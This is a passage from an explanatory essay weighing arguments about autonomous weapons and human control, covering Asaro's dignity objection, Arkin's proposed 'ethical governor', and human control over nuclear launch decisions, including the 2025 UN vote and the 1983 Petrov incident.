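Having people in charge doesn't guarantee accountability either. People approved the strike on the school at Minab, and seven months later the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility. Someone *could* justly be held responsible for that strike, which is Sparrow's point, but this does little for the families if nobody is.

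### Judgement and dignity

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. He compares killing in war with a criminal trial. A defendant is entitled to have a person weigh the evidence, and a verdict from software would deny that right even if the software were usually correct. He argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity likewise require a person to consider the particular circumstances. In his view, a machine can sort data by a rule but cannot recognise the value of the life it is about to end, and killing someone without that recognition violates their dignity.

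No test result would answer this objection. Asaro accepts that technology might help people distinguish targets better, but he thinks people must still make the decision. With our drone, his rule means accepting three additional wrongful attacks in every 1,000 to keep people in charge. The civilians who would die in those attacks have a claim too, and most would presumably prefer a weapon that spared them, even if its use were undignified.

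Someone who shares Asaro's concern could treat dignity as one important consideration among several. A prohibition might then be right if machines and soldiers make about the same number of errors, but wrong if machines make a tenth as many. This position is probably more persuasive, though it makes the prohibition depend again on evidence about error rates.

It is also unclear how much recognition people receive in war now. A gunner who fires at map coordinates 20 kilometres away never sees the people he kills. Asaro can answer that somebody still decided the attack was justified, but his argument then requires that person to actually deliberate rather than just sign off. The hurried checks alleged in the Lavender case would not meet that standard. Asaro's objection therefore extends to some decision-support systems, which the Geneva definition leaves out.

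### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait to fire until it is sure of a target. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, may have better sensors, and can combine information faster than people can. It would not ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects to see, as frightened people often do. It could also report soldiers who commit crimes.

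Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a component that checks each planned attack against coded rules and blocks any that breaks them. The governor can be only as good as the information it receives, so it would probably not have caught the wrong database entry at Minab. His survey shows that people behave badly, but it contains no data on machines for comparison. His essay presents the superiority of machines as a goal for research.

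If our drone existed, Arkin would have been right about its errors, and people who oppose autonomous weapons only because of errors should change their minds. But he does not think anyone should field such weapons based on a prediction. He has supported a moratorium until researchers show that the machines can meet the standard, so his position is much closer to Amodei's than to the Pentagon's.

The hypothetical also omits unlawful orders. A soldier told to shoot protesters may refuse, and dictators have fallen when enough soldiers refused. Arkin suggests that a robot could refuse as well, but the government giving the order would also control the robot's rules. A machine that does exactly what its users intend would be dangerous in this situation because it would reliably carry out the order.

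### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not base this limit on an estimate of how often an AI system would launch wrongly, or say that it would end if the system improved.

There is a good case for adopting this limit without a test, because nobody can collect a sample of real nuclear attacks. If a wrong launch did a million times as much harm as a correct decision did good, a test would need about three million realistic exercises without a failure, by the same calculations used for the drone. Supporters of the limit also give up little, since few leaders want to hand over this decision, and each side gains if the other observes the limit.

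Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that faster missiles might leave an American president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system to guarantee retaliation. Such a system might deter a surprise attack, but it might also retaliate irreversibly for an attack that had not happened.

States that agree on the principle of human control over nuclear decisions have not agreed on a rule. The first version of the US-led political declaration, from February 2023, called for such control, but the version that states endorsed that November left this out. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons, voted against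 the resolution, as did Israel, which is widely believed to have them. They may have objected to its scope, which goes far beyond the decision to launch, and to the Assembly telling them how to run their forces.

The difference in scope matters because a leader relies on what those other systems report when deciding whether to launch. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. He was right, but he had a reason to doubt the computer and enough independence to act on it. A president with six minutes to respond to a warning that software has already sorted and summarized may lack both. A launch ordered under those conditions would still comply with what Biden and Xi agreed.
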